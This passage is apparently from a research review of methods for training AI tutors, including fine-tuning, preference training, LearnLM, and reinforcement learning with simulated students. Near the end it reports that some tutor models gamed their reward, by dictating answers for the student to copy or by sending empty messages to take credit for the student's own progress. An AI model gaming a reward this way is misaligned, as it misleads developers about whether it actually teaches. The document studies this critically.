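Developers can also build material into the model itself. In *From Lexicon to AI*, Mantri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) used Hindi WordNet, a dictionary in which experts have linked words by meaning, to create 1.25 million question-and-answer pairs. These cover facts such as the classification of a rose as an organism, a plant and a flowering plant. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on the pairs. The resulting tutor, Shabdabot, answers from what it learned, without retrieving dictionary entries for each question.

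Mantri and colleagues compared it with the original Gemma and three larger models on 40 questions at each of five levels. All the models received the same prompts, which asked for two or three simple sentences for beginners and at least ten technical ones for experts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer out of 100 for clarity, accuracy, examples, language and educational value at the intended level.

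| Model | Average score | Standard deviation | Similarity to experts' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shabdabot | 91.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 5.7 | 0.705 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.9 | 6.4 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 12B, before fine-tuning | 80.8 | 2.4 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 7.4 | 0.762 |

Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score by about 10 points and more than halved its standard deviation. That standard deviation appears to measure the spread across 200 answers to different questions and levels, not across repeated answers to the same question, though Mantri and colleagues treat the drop as evidence of reliability. Their statistical test used 1,000 results for five models, which is consistent with one answer per question and level. They also checked the judge over several runs but don't say how many. Shabdabot's scores therefore varied less across questions, but the quality of its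 answers could still vary if a student asked the same thing twice.

The gain appears only in Claude's scores. Fine-tuning made no significant difference on the other measure, similarity to answers written by experts. Linguists checked a random subset of Claude's scores and approved of how it had applied the rubric, but Mantri and colleagues don't report the size of the subset or a figure for agreement. They also give Shabdabot's average at each of the five levels as between 83.0 and 83.8, which is impossible if its overall average is 91.0. The scores for the five criteria add up to 91.0, so the error may be in the figures for the levels, but the inconsistency weakens the claim that the tutor adapted better to each level.

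### When retrieval finds the wrong material

Chen and colleagues' best search method ranked the right textbook page first for 68.6 per cent of questions. Of the 150 misses, 46 per cent were within two pages of the right one and another 17 per cent were elsewhere in the same chapter. A student loses little if sent to a theorem instead of its proof. But 35 per cent of the misses were pages from a different chapter, often chosen because they used the same terms in another context. A model that relies on such a page could confuse the student.

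Retrieving more pages reduces the risk of missing the right one. The right page was among the top three for 91.0 per cent of questions and among the top ten for 99.4 per cent. But with this search method, the answer score rose only from 0.543 with three pages to 0.547 with ten. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reorder the top five pages made the order worse, with the right page first only 59.3 per cent of the time. The model also sometimes named pages that the search hadn't found.

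Chen and colleagues also tried GraphRAG, a more elaborate search that first builds a network of the concepts in a book, somewhat like a curriculum map. Its answers were slightly worse than the best ones from ordinary retrieval, even though it put about 47,000 tokens (words or word fragments) into each prompt, compared with 3,700 for five pages. A network may be more useful for questions that connect several chapters.

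Finding the right textbook page would probably be harder with real students' questions. The test questions shared 72 per cent of their words with the right page, which explains why simple word matching beat two of the five embedding models. A student who asks why "the domino thing" proves every case may use none of the terms on the textbook's page about induction.

How the software splits a text also matters, because cutting after a fixed number of characters can separate a worked example from its explanation. One of Wahid and colleagues' two grounded methods tried to keep each example together. It produced four more valid questions in 100 than the other method, a difference that could easily be chance. *TeachMateGPT* (2026), which writes science assessments from Bangladeshi Class 8 textbooks, stores each passage with its place in the book and links to its neighbours, so that the search can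 fetch the surrounding text. It also withholds its output when the textbook doesn't cover enough of the request. Without such a check, a tutor would fill the gap from its general training, and the student might assume that the answer came from the course.

Even perfect retrieval can't correct a poor source. One of the entries that Mantri and colleagues used for training describes the Sun as the principal planet of the solar system. This may be because the Hindi word for planet traditionally includes the Sun in astrology, but the entry would mislead a child in a science lesson. In a retrieval system, a teacher could correct the passage and the next reply would use the new text, but Shabdabot's developers would have to correct the training data and retrain the model.

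### When the tutor teaches the right material badly

An AI tutor can retrieve the right passage and still give away the answer. In *PedRAG*, Nkambou, Nfor and Kengne tried to solve this by retrieving advice on teaching instead of subject content. They used GPT-4o to extract 31 teaching actions, and 47 rules for choosing among them, from about 85 pages on the Socratic method, in which a teacher guides a student by asking questions. After each student message, the system updates its estimate of the student's state, including signs of frustration, then uses the rules to choose an action and adds it to the prompt. If the student makes no progress, the system can switch to another action.

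The researchers compared PedRAG with a baseline tutor and with one that had only a written instruction to follow the method. Each tutor held 48 conversations with simulated students, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply broke one of the method's principles.

| Tutor | Replies that broke the method | Simulated students who reached mastery |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.9% | 20.8% |
| Instruction only | 20.7% | 43.8% |
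| PedRAG | 11.1% | 87.5% |

In one example, a student asks what 7 times 8 is. The tutor given only an instruction answers 56 and then proposes exploring why, which sounds Socratic but comes after it has given the answer. PedRAG instead asks what the student knows about multiplying by 7.

The experiment doesn't show that retrieval caused the improvement, because PedRAG also tracked the student and monitored its own replies. GPT-4o was both tutor and judge, and it assessed how closely replies followed one method, which isn't the same as how well they taught. When an unsure student asked, "Am I doing this right?", the judge counted a simple "Yes, that's correct!" as a critical violation, although an anxious student might need that reassurance. Nkambou and colleagues accept that strict Socratic questioning can be the wrong choice for a frustrated learner. They attribute about 40 per cent of PedRAG's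 remaining failures to its asking more questions when the student needed direct support.

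## How does further training on teaching examples change a model?

Further training on teaching examples changes a model's tendency to help directly by making a good tutor's replies more probable, whereas system instructions and retrieved advice leave that tendency in place. The training could make the model's teaching better on average, make it more consistent, or change only its style.

### Imitating a tutor

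In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce what tutors wrote in a collection of dialogues. Developers cut each dialogue into examples, with the conversation so far as the input and the tutor's next reply as the target. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, turned 2,861 mathematics conversations into 18,609 examples in this way. Training then reduces a quantity called the loss:

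L = −Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation so far, yₜ is the word at position t in the tutor's reply, and π is the probability the model gives that word after seeing everything before it. Suppose a student asks "Is x = 2?", the tutor's reply begins with "Try", and the model gives "Try" a probability of 0.05. That word adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.2, the word adds only about 1.6.

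Training should use the student's messages only as input. In *CoDAE*, Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on whole dialogues sometimes wrote the student's part instead of the tutor's. The researchers fixed this by calculating the loss only on the tutor's guidance.

A fine-tuned model copies whatever its examples contain, and real tutors' replies can be poor examples. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.1 8B on replies that people had written while tutoring a simulated student. GPT-4o then scored replies from 1 to 10. The original Llama, with the scoring criteria in its prompt, averaged 7.20, the human tutors 6.97 and the fine-tuned model 4.73. Only 21 per cent of the fine-tuned model's replies contained a useful hint, compared with 64 per cent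 of the original's.

*TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of English tutoring, suggests a reason. Teachers' messages are full of brief acknowledgements and changes of topic, and a model can learn to be brief without learning how the teacher decided what to say. For example, "Are you sure?" is rarely useful unless the tutor has spotted a mistake the student can find.

Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on replies written by GPT-4o, which raised its score substantially, to 8.93. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so some of the gain may come from it giving higher scores to replies in its own style.

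### Learning from pairs of replies

Fine-tuning shows a model only good replies, while preference training pairs each good reply with a worse one to show the model what to avoid. *EduDial* (2025) uses fine-tuning to teach a five-stage lesson structure, then preference training to teach which strategies suit which type of student.

Most of this work uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For one pair of replies, its loss is:

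L = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − ln( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

- x is the conversation so far.
- y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole reply.
- π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy, made before preference training began, gives to the same reply.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model moves away from the frozen copy.
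- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For the earlier question "Is x = 2?", about 3x + 5 = 20, the preferred reply is "Put 2 in place of x. What do you get?" and the rejected one is "No, x is 5." Suppose the frozen copy gives the first a probability of 0.001 and the second 0.004. Real values are usually far smaller, but only the ratios matter.

The model and its copy start out identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the question to 0.002 and halves that of the answer to 0.002, the expression in square brackets becomes ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.386. With β at 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(0.139), or about 0.626. With β at 0.5, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.405, leaving less to gain from changing the model further. A low β therefore allows a larger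 change in behaviour.

The model in this example is still as likely to give the answer as to ask the question. The loss measures change relative to the copy, so reversing a strong habit takes a large change. The loss would be the same if the probabilities of both replies had fallen to 0.0005, because the rejected reply's probability would have fallen by a factor four times as large as the preferred one's. The lost probability would then go to other replies that nobody had compared. Petukhova and colleagues guard against this by adding a term to the loss that rewards keeping the preferred reply probable.

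### Pedagogical alignment as a preference problem

Sonkar and colleagues were among the first to treat good teaching as a preference for some replies over others. Expert comparisons are expensive, so they built their pairs of better and worse replies without them. GPT-4 wrote 1,738 conversations between a student and a tutor about topics from biology textbooks. Before each reply, the tutor had to label the quality of the student's last answer, the action to take and the progress on the current sub-problem. The possible actions included pointing out the error and giving a hint, or supplying the solution after several failed attempts.

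The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on 600 of these conversations. They then had GPT-4 and each fine-tuned model respond at the same points in other conversations. Wherever any of the labels differed, they marked GPT-4's reply as preferred and the fine-tuned model's as rejected, which assumes that GPT-4 was always right.

On held-out conversations, the fine-tuned Llama chose the expected labels 64 per cent of the time, and DPO raised this to 77 per cent. Mistral rose from 65 to 74 per cent. Zephyr's gain, from 23 to 73 per cent, was larger mostly because its fine-tuning had gone badly. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 about the situation and the action, not the quality of the tutor's replies. The preference-trained models had also learned from 600 more conversations than the fine-tuned ones, which may explain some of the gain.

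A second test casts doubt on how much preference training did to stop models giving solutions. Sonkar and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. For the original Llama, hints and direct solutions had nearly equal perplexities of 2.02 and 2.04. After fine-tuning, the figures were 1.77 and 2.44, and after preference training with DPO they were 1.70 and 2.45. The researchers credit preference training with a dramatic shift towards guidance, but fine-tuning had already produced between 81 and 95 per cent of the increase in this gap, depending on the model.

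Preference training kept accuracy steadier over a conversation than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned Llama's accuracy fell from 75 per cent in the first round to 60 per cent by the eighth, while the preference-trained versions stayed at about 75. But each test reply seems to have followed earlier turns written by GPT-4 rather than by the model itself, so the result doesn't show how well a tutor continues from its own mistakes.

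### What the pairs leave out

Newer studies build pairs of replies that differ in a known way. Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 write a good reply to a student's mistake. GPT-4.1 then made minimal changes that worsened the reply in one respect at a time, such as adding a false statement, failing to mention the mistake or giving away the final answer. This produced 29,390 pairs. Attempts to make a reply less clear often produced harmless paraphrases, so the researchers gave those pairs half the weight.

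GPT-5 then checked whether each tutor's replies were factual, meaning that they contained no invented numbers or false statements and didn't attribute to the student errors they hadn't made. The table shows the percentage that passed. The trained tutors were given the correct solution and told whether the student was right.

| Tutor | Student was wrong | Student was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, original | 16 | 59 |
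| After fine-tuning | 76 | 93 |
| After DPO | 71 | 63 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 2 | 24 |
| After fine-tuning | 40 | 78 |
| After DPO | 43 | 76 |
| After DPO with 20,000 extra pairs | 57 | 82 |

Fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. DPO then made GPT-4.1 nano much less reliable with students who had solved the problem correctly. The same decline occurred, often less severely, in eight of the nine comparisons between fine-tuning and DPO on the original data. These comparisons covered three models and different amounts of information.

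A likely explanation is that all of these pairs concerned a student who had made a mistake, so the preferred reply always addressed an error. A model trained only on such pairs may start to find errors in correct work. The extra pairs, in which the rejected reply contained a wrong number, improved Qwen's results for both groups.

People noticed the second stage of training, DPO, less than the first, fine-tuning. Ten annotators from language-processing research compared replies in 35 dialogues and could call a pair equal. They preferred the fine-tuned Qwen to the original in 67.6 per cent of comparisons, but preferred the final DPO version to the fine-tuned one in 35.3 per cent.

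Another way to choose pairs is to predict what the student will do next. Scarlatos and colleagues scored each candidate reply by averaging GPT-4o's rating with the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct. A reply with a rating of 0.9 and a predicted chance of 0.7 scores 0.8, so it would be preferred to any reply scoring below 0.7. DPO on these pairs raised the predicted chance of a correct answer from 47 to 65 per cent and GPT-4o's score from 8.93 to 9.37. But a tutor can also raise the chance of a correct answer by asking an easier question, so this target could reward over-scaffolding. The rating is included partly to prevent that.

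### LearnLM: training a model to follow teaching instructions

All these methods build one idea of good teaching into the model. Google tried something different with LearnLM, a version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model. Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues (2024) explain in *LearnLM* that feedback on an earlier version from schools, companies and other organisations changed the plan.

Google concluded that nobody could define ideal tutoring for every age, subject, language and culture, and that the right behaviour in one setting could be wrong in another. Developers most wanted a model that reliably followed their instructions, such as not giving away the answer, even when a student tried to get round them. Fine-tuning a separate model for each product could work for a while, but was expensive and had to be repeated whenever a better general model appeared.

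The team therefore trained LearnLM to follow teaching instructions. Each conversation in the fine-tuning data began with a different system instruction that described how the tutor in that conversation behaved. For example, an instruction might tell the tutor not to reveal the answer, or to move on after three correct replies. The instructions had to be specific, because vague ones wouldn't help the model predict the tutor's next message, and the model would learn to ignore them.

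Human raters then judged how well each reply followed the instruction. Google trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for reinforcement learning. Modi and colleagues found this much more effective than fine-tuning alone, and they attribute the difference to the subtle distinctions raters made about how to interpret an instruction over a long conversation.

Google had previously trained its teaching model after Gemini's ordinary training was complete. For LearnLM, it also mixed the teaching data into Gemini's own fine-tuning, reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages, instead of adding it afterwards. This was meant to keep the model from losing other skills, such as reasoning and factual accuracy. Adak and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training on tutoring dialogues made models worse at both of these and at common sense. The specific instructions made it possible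 to mix in the teaching data, because the model could learn to hold back answers when instructed to and to give them otherwise.

### What LearnLM's evaluation measured

The team wrote 49 scenarios for the evaluation, each with a subject, a learning goal, a description of the learner and a system instruction. At least 168 people with advanced degrees and tutoring experience played the learners. Each player acted out a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the original Gemini 1.5 Pro, without knowing which was which. This produced 2,360 conversations. A separate group of at least 228 experts read them and made 10,192 assessments, with about three experts for each pair of conversations.

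On average, these experts preferred LearnLM by 31 per cent over GPT-4o, 11 per cent over Claude and 13 per cent over LearnLM's own base model. These percentages measure how strongly the experts preferred LearnLM on a seven-point scale, not how often they preferred it. If 100 per cent means that every expert strongly preferred LearnLM, 13 per cent is about 0.4 of a point from neutral, on a scale that runs three points in each direction.

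The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative, since the two models differ mainly in the teaching data. LearnLM also scored highest in every category of the teaching rubric, with its largest leads in encouraging active learning, reflection and curiosity. The experts therefore rated its teaching better on average. The published uncertainty ranges show how precisely the team estimated each average, not how much LearnLM's teaching varied from one conversation to the next.

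The people who had played the learners were less impressed, and had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude. They more often mentioned being challenged or not being given the answers when they preferred LearnLM, and clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation when they preferred another model. One thought LearnLM had held back answers from a student who clearly needed them. Readers and role-players may have valued different things. Neither group consisted of students, a gap that a later classroom trial addressed.

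LearnLM began as an experimental model for developers, but Google added part of the model's training data to Gemini 2.0 within weeks. One advantage of the new method was that it could improve the main model without turning every conversation into a lesson.

### More questions, weaker explanations

*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents KMP-Bench, a later benchmark that shows what this kind of training had changed. It covers school mathematics up to grade 8. Each test stops a dialogue just before the tutor speaks, tells the model which of six teaching principles to apply, and compares the model's reply with the tutor's reply in the dialogue. The score is the percentage of criteria on which the model's reply wins. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the replies and agreed with human annotators about 90 per cent of the time.

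The researchers also built a training set of 150,000 dialogues. For each dialogue, a language model planned the lesson, gave the student particular gaps in knowledge and assigned principles to the tutor's moves. A separate step then wrote out the conversation. The researchers mixed these dialogues with 208,000 general conversations to train the base version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model specialised in solving problems. The table compares the trained model with Alibaba's own assistant version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and compares LearnLM 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

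| Principle | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Trained on the dialogues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | LearnLM 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 17.5 | 29.3 | 51.1 | 77.3 |
| Questioning | 25.5 | 43.0 | 50.8 | 73.5 |
| Practice | 23.2 | 39.8 | 42.2 | 67.6 |
| Feedback | 22.6 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 63.9 |
| Explanation | 41.7 | 47.0 | 49.9 | 42.7 |
| Modelling (showing how) | 34.5 | 38.5 | 34.2 | 24.9 |
| Overall | 23.6 | 37.0 | 41.1 | 58.6 |

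LearnLM has a much higher average than Gemini but is worse at explaining and at showing a student how to do something, which would probably affect beginners most. Its scores for the six principles range from 24.9 to 77.3, while Gemini's range from 34.2 to 51.1, so in this respect the training made teaching less even. The instructions in these tests specified when to explain or demonstrate, so LearnLM was also failing to follow teaching instructions, which Google had trained it to do.

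The Qwen model improved on all six principles, and its performance across them became somewhat more even, but it again improved least in explanation and modelling. Tutoring data may generally favour questions because the people who write it are trying to correct the habit of giving answers.

Training on dialogues did not make this model a strong tutor. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, which is the same size and has no special training in teaching, scored higher, at 54.7 overall. Training on the 150,000 dialogues therefore closed less than half of the gap between the mathematics model and the general-purpose one. Some of that gain may also have come from the general conversations in the training mixture.

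Training on the dialogues helped more with narrower skills. The model's score for finding a student's first error, explaining it and correcting the solution rose from 3.4 to 49.0, compared with 34.9 for the ordinary Qwen. Its score for solving problems over several turns rose only slightly, from 76.1 to 77.5 per cent.

### When fine-tuning makes a tutor worse

Yuan and colleagues show that the same data can help one model and damage another. They started with real homework conversations between students and a tutor based on GPT-4, more than half of them in economics. Many students had written only "ok" or "idk", and the tutor had often responded by giving them the next step. A larger Qwen model rewrote these conversations into 2,901 dialogues in which the tutor guided the student's reasoning. They also added cases, with replies written by hand, in which a student demands the answer, keeps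 saying "I don't know" or makes emotional threats.

Researchers fine-tuned four models and tested them on 1,000 messages, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The table shows results before and after training on the full set. Ratings run from 1 to 5, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Gave the answer | Clarity | Reasoning | Helpfulness as teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% → 51% | 4.78 → 4.34 | 4.58 → 4.31 | 4.13 (1.30) → 3.04 (1.55) |
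| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 28% | 4.79 → 4.83 | 4.79 → 4.81 | 3.89 (1.42) → 4.05 (1.36) |
| InternLM3 8B | 33% → 32% | 4.60 → 4.62 | 4.65 → 4.66 | 3.74 (1.46) → 3.62 (1.60) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% → 6% | 4.93 → 4.95 | 4.62 → 4.62 | 4.54 (0.97) → 4.70 (0.79) |

Llama became less clear, reasoned less well and gave away the answer far more often, the opposite of what the training was for. Leaving out some or all of the added cases reduced the damage but didn't remove it. InternLM also taught slightly worse and became easier to manipulate with hostile prompts. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvements as consistent across most models.

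They suggest that extra training may disrupt a model that already explains things well. This can't fully account for the results, because Gemma started with better scores than Llama and still improved. The gains for Qwen and Gemma were small, perhaps because every model, trained or not, was also instructed to guide the student without giving the answer, which left less for the training to improve.

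Helpfulness scores varied less in the two models whose average rose and more in the two whose average fell. This is partly an effect of the five-point scale, because scores near the top have less room to vary.

### Does training make teaching steadier?

*TACT* has the clearest figures on spread. Yang and colleagues used 260 real English lessons that two teachers gave to 13 learners by text chat. They sorted the teachers' moves into 13 strategies, including hinting, flagging an error, correcting it directly and simply acknowledging what the learner said. Acknowledgement matters because a language tutor who corrects every sentence makes conversation difficult.

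They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, on the teachers' replies. They then used reinforcement learning without a simulated student. The model wrote eight possible replies to each message, a DeepSeek model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. The DeepSeek model was given the real teacher's reply and its strategy, and it penalised replies that gave away too much.

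On 78 test situations, scored from 0 to 1, the original model averaged 0.629 with a standard deviation of 0.277. Fine-tuning hardly changed either figure (0.663 and 0.279). After reinforcement learning, the average rose to 0.832 and the standard deviation fell to 0.203. The share of replies that gave away the answer or helped too much fell from 34.6 to 2.6 per cent.

The poor result for fine-tuning is weak evidence about the method, because the version the researchers chose was trained on only about 150 of the 2,702 examples, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was extremely low. The large gain after reinforcement learning also deserves somewhat less weight, because the same DeepSeek model applied much the same criteria in training and in the test.

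Part of that gain is a change of style. Of the five criteria, keeping replies short and focused improved the most, from 0.561 to 0.878, and training had limited replies to 96 tokens. Choosing the right teaching move improved less, from 0.516 to 0.692. Brevity can still matter for teaching. When a learner asked whether an exercise used only phrasal verbs with "set", the original model wrongly said "Not quite!" and listed other verbs, while the real teacher simply said yes.

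*Improving Pedagogical Structure in AI Tutors* (2026), from the Universidad de Los Andes in Colombia, also reports steadier explanations after fine-tuning and only modest gains from instructions. It used mathematics problems and simulated dialogues. In *TACT*, each model answered each test message once, at temperature zero, so the smaller spread is across situations rather than repeated runs.

Yang and colleagues had 50 learners each hold four short conversations with unnamed tutors and rate the tutors from 1 to 7. The trained model averaged 5.54 and the original 5.15. The gain was largest for encouragement, at 0.58 points, and smallest for helping learners correct their own mistakes, at 0.20.

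## Can a model learn to teach by practising on simulated students?

Fine-tuning and preference training mostly use conversations that others have already had. The model learns which reply is better at a given point, but it doesn't have to respond to what the student does next. In reinforcement learning with a simulated student, the tutor model holds whole conversations with that student, and training reinforces what it did in the ones that went best.

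In a typical training run by Macina and colleagues, the tutor model holds 256 conversations at each of 100 steps, or 25,600 in all, within 10 to 12 hours. A school could not easily supply enough pupils for this, so another language model plays the student. The value of the practice therefore depends on how closely that model resembles a real learner.

### The training loop

1. The software gives the tutor and the simulated student a problem, such as 3x + 5 = 20. They exchange messages until the tutor ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
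2. They hold several separate conversations about the same problem. These differ because both models choose their words partly by chance.
3. The software scores each conversation, for example by testing the student afterwards and asking a model judge about the teaching.
4. It compares the scores and adjusts the tutor, so that the tutor's words in the better conversations become more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The student model stays the same.
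5. The adjusted tutor goes on to new problems.

A common method for the fourth step is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It gives each conversation an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the conversation went than the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for conversation i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the conversations about that problem. In the invented example below, the reward is the share of the student's later attempts that are correct, minus 0.8 if a judge rejects the teaching.

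| What the tutor does | Student's success | Judge | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 1.0 | Rejects | 0.2 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
| Asks the student to check a guess | 0.8 | Accepts | 0.8 | +1.34 | +0.45 |
| Gives a hint about the first step | 0.6 | Accepts | 0.6 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Asks vague questions | 0.4 | Accepts | 0.4 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

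The rewards average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of about 0.224, so the second conversation's advantage is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.224, or 1.34. Without the penalty, training would most strongly reinforce stating the answer.

Each conversation is compared only with the others in its group, so a hard problem doesn't count against the tutor. But if all four conversations get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the tutor learns nothing from them. Every message in a conversation also gets the same advantage, so a pointless remark in a good conversation becomes more probable along with the question that helped. It takes many conversations for training to distinguish the helpful question from the pointless remark.

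### Rewarding both success and teaching

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) used this loop to turn Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, into a mathematics tutor. Llama 3.1 8B simulated the student on 10,000 problems that it could solve unaided between 1 and 60 per cent of the time. The tutor held eight conversations about each problem. The training required problems with known numerical answers, but no human ratings or example dialogues.

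Their reward has the same form as the one in the example:

reward = success − λ × rejection

Success is the share of correct answers when the student attempts the problem several times after the conversation. A larger Qwen model judged each conversation four times, twice on whether the tutor gave away the answer and twice on helpfulness. Rejection is 1 if any of the four verdicts was negative, and 0 otherwise. Developers can change the penalty λ to choose how much student success to give up for better teaching.

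The table shows results on 500 new problems. A model from a different family judged whether the tutor gave away the solution. The teaching score comes from MathTutorBench's reward model, which the researchers did not use in training.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Gave away the solution (%) | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
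| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 2.7 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this behaviour and lowered student success by only about five points. At 0.75, the tutor did better than the original model on all three measures. But raising the penalty from 0.75 to 1.0 increased the share of conversations with a giveaway from 10.6 to 18.4 per cent, so some differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance in training.

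Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM's students improved so little because the model withholds too much. Their test can't establish this, because the student attempted the same problem again with the whole conversation still in view. A tutor that reveals more will usually do better on such a test, whether or not the student has learned anything.

They also report that reinforcement learning preserved the model's other skills better than fine-tuning did. One version trained this way lost less than 2 points on each of three general tests, while a fine-tuned one lost 7 and 9 points on the two that covered mathematics. But the version with λ at 0.75 scored 79 per cent on MathTutorBench's problem-solving test, down from 87 and close to the fine-tuned model's 77.

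### Testing the student on a different problem

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and Sachan, who had both worked on that study, changed the test. After the conversation, their simulated student attempts a variant of the problem and can see only its own messages, much like a pupil working from notes. For example, after discussing the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, it has to find the sum for 34,034. The tutor can therefore raise the reward only through what it gets the student to write.

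This test still doesn't distinguish well between good and bad tutors. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor gave away the solution in 83 per cent of conversations and the original Qwen2.5 7B did so in 93 per cent, yet their students gained +0.13 and +0.14 respectively. Macina and colleagues put the gains from competent tutors between +0.19 and +0.29. For a student that solved 4 of 16 attempts beforehand, a gain of +0.14 means solving nearly 6 afterwards, and +0.29 means solving 7 or 8.

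The original Qwen3 14B was the only tutor at the lower end of the competent range, with a student gain of +0.19, and it gave away the solution in 98 per cent of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was only slightly higher, at +0.21, although it gave away the solution in just 5 per cent. The software cut about a quarter of Qwen3's conversations short, which probably lowered its students' gain.

Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. A student model ends up with an example in its notes whether it worked through the problem or merely copied out the solution. During development, some tutors therefore stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which kept the answer in the student's notes after the software hid the tutor's words. Others sent empty messages and were credited with the gain that the student made alone. In the final version,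 the judge that checks the tutor's accuracy also rejects tutors that dictate what the student should write.

The giveaway rates in the two studies are not comparable. The same model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave away the solution in 29 per cent of conversations in the first study and 93 per cent in the second. The second study used a broader definition of a giveaway, which included naming the method before the student had tried anything and asking a question that revealed the key step, such as what the student gets after factoring out x. The studies also used different prompts and judging models.

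Training with the full reward improved the tutors on tests they had not practised for. The researchers replayed 100 TutorMoments situations with a plain prompt and a different simulated student. The largest model's score for appropriate scaffolding rose from 0.60 to 0.96, and its score for rigour from 0.31 to 0.44. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 per cent of its moves, while requests for justification rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent. The reward does not refer to justification, but asking for it gets the student to write down reasoning that will still be visible in the test. But with the scoring criteria in the prompt, the trained model reached only 0.67 for rigour, against 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8.

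### Students who learn too easily

A simulated student that improves almost regardless of the tutoring is a poor substitute for a child. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between simulated and real students. The researchers took real online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics, cut each transcript off before a student's message, and had models write that message.

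One of the simulated students was GPT-4.1, with nearly the same instructions that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had given their simulated student. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2.2 per cent of the time. Giving it a summary of how that student behaved in the conversation raised this to 18.7 per cent. A small Llama model fine-tuned on real students' messages reached 6.6 per cent. But it correctly predicted what kind of message came next, such as an answer or a request for information, 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4.1.

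No simulator could predict every error, since the same child might make a different mistake on another day, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score. Consistent biases are harder to excuse, and Scarlatos and colleagues found that models given only a prompt to simulate students answered correctly too often and wrote too much. When a tutor asked a student if they were happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a simulated one wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

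Reading tests show the same bias on a larger scale. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. In the half of the data used for evaluation, the pupils averaged 69 per cent. Six models scored between 96 and 99 per cent, even though they were told to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might sometimes be wrong. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of these models did, and more capable models were less realistic. The gap narrowed when the model had to answer from a limited set of facts it had noted from the text, a rough imitation of a child's working memory.

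A realistic simulated student has to make errors like a learner's, not just score lower. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier research in which prompts that weakened a model's performance did not reliably produce such errors.

Conversation can make the problem worse. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated children that teachers use for practice, each with a fixed misconception, for example about borrowing in subtraction. The researchers replayed moments when a simulated child had shown knowledge it was not supposed to have. In the subtraction task, GPT-5.3 broke character again in 62 per cent of cases when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 70 to 90 per cent when it also had the conversation. These moments were chosen because the simulation had failed, so the figures don't show how common such failures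 are. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it slightly less faithful to its role in conversations.

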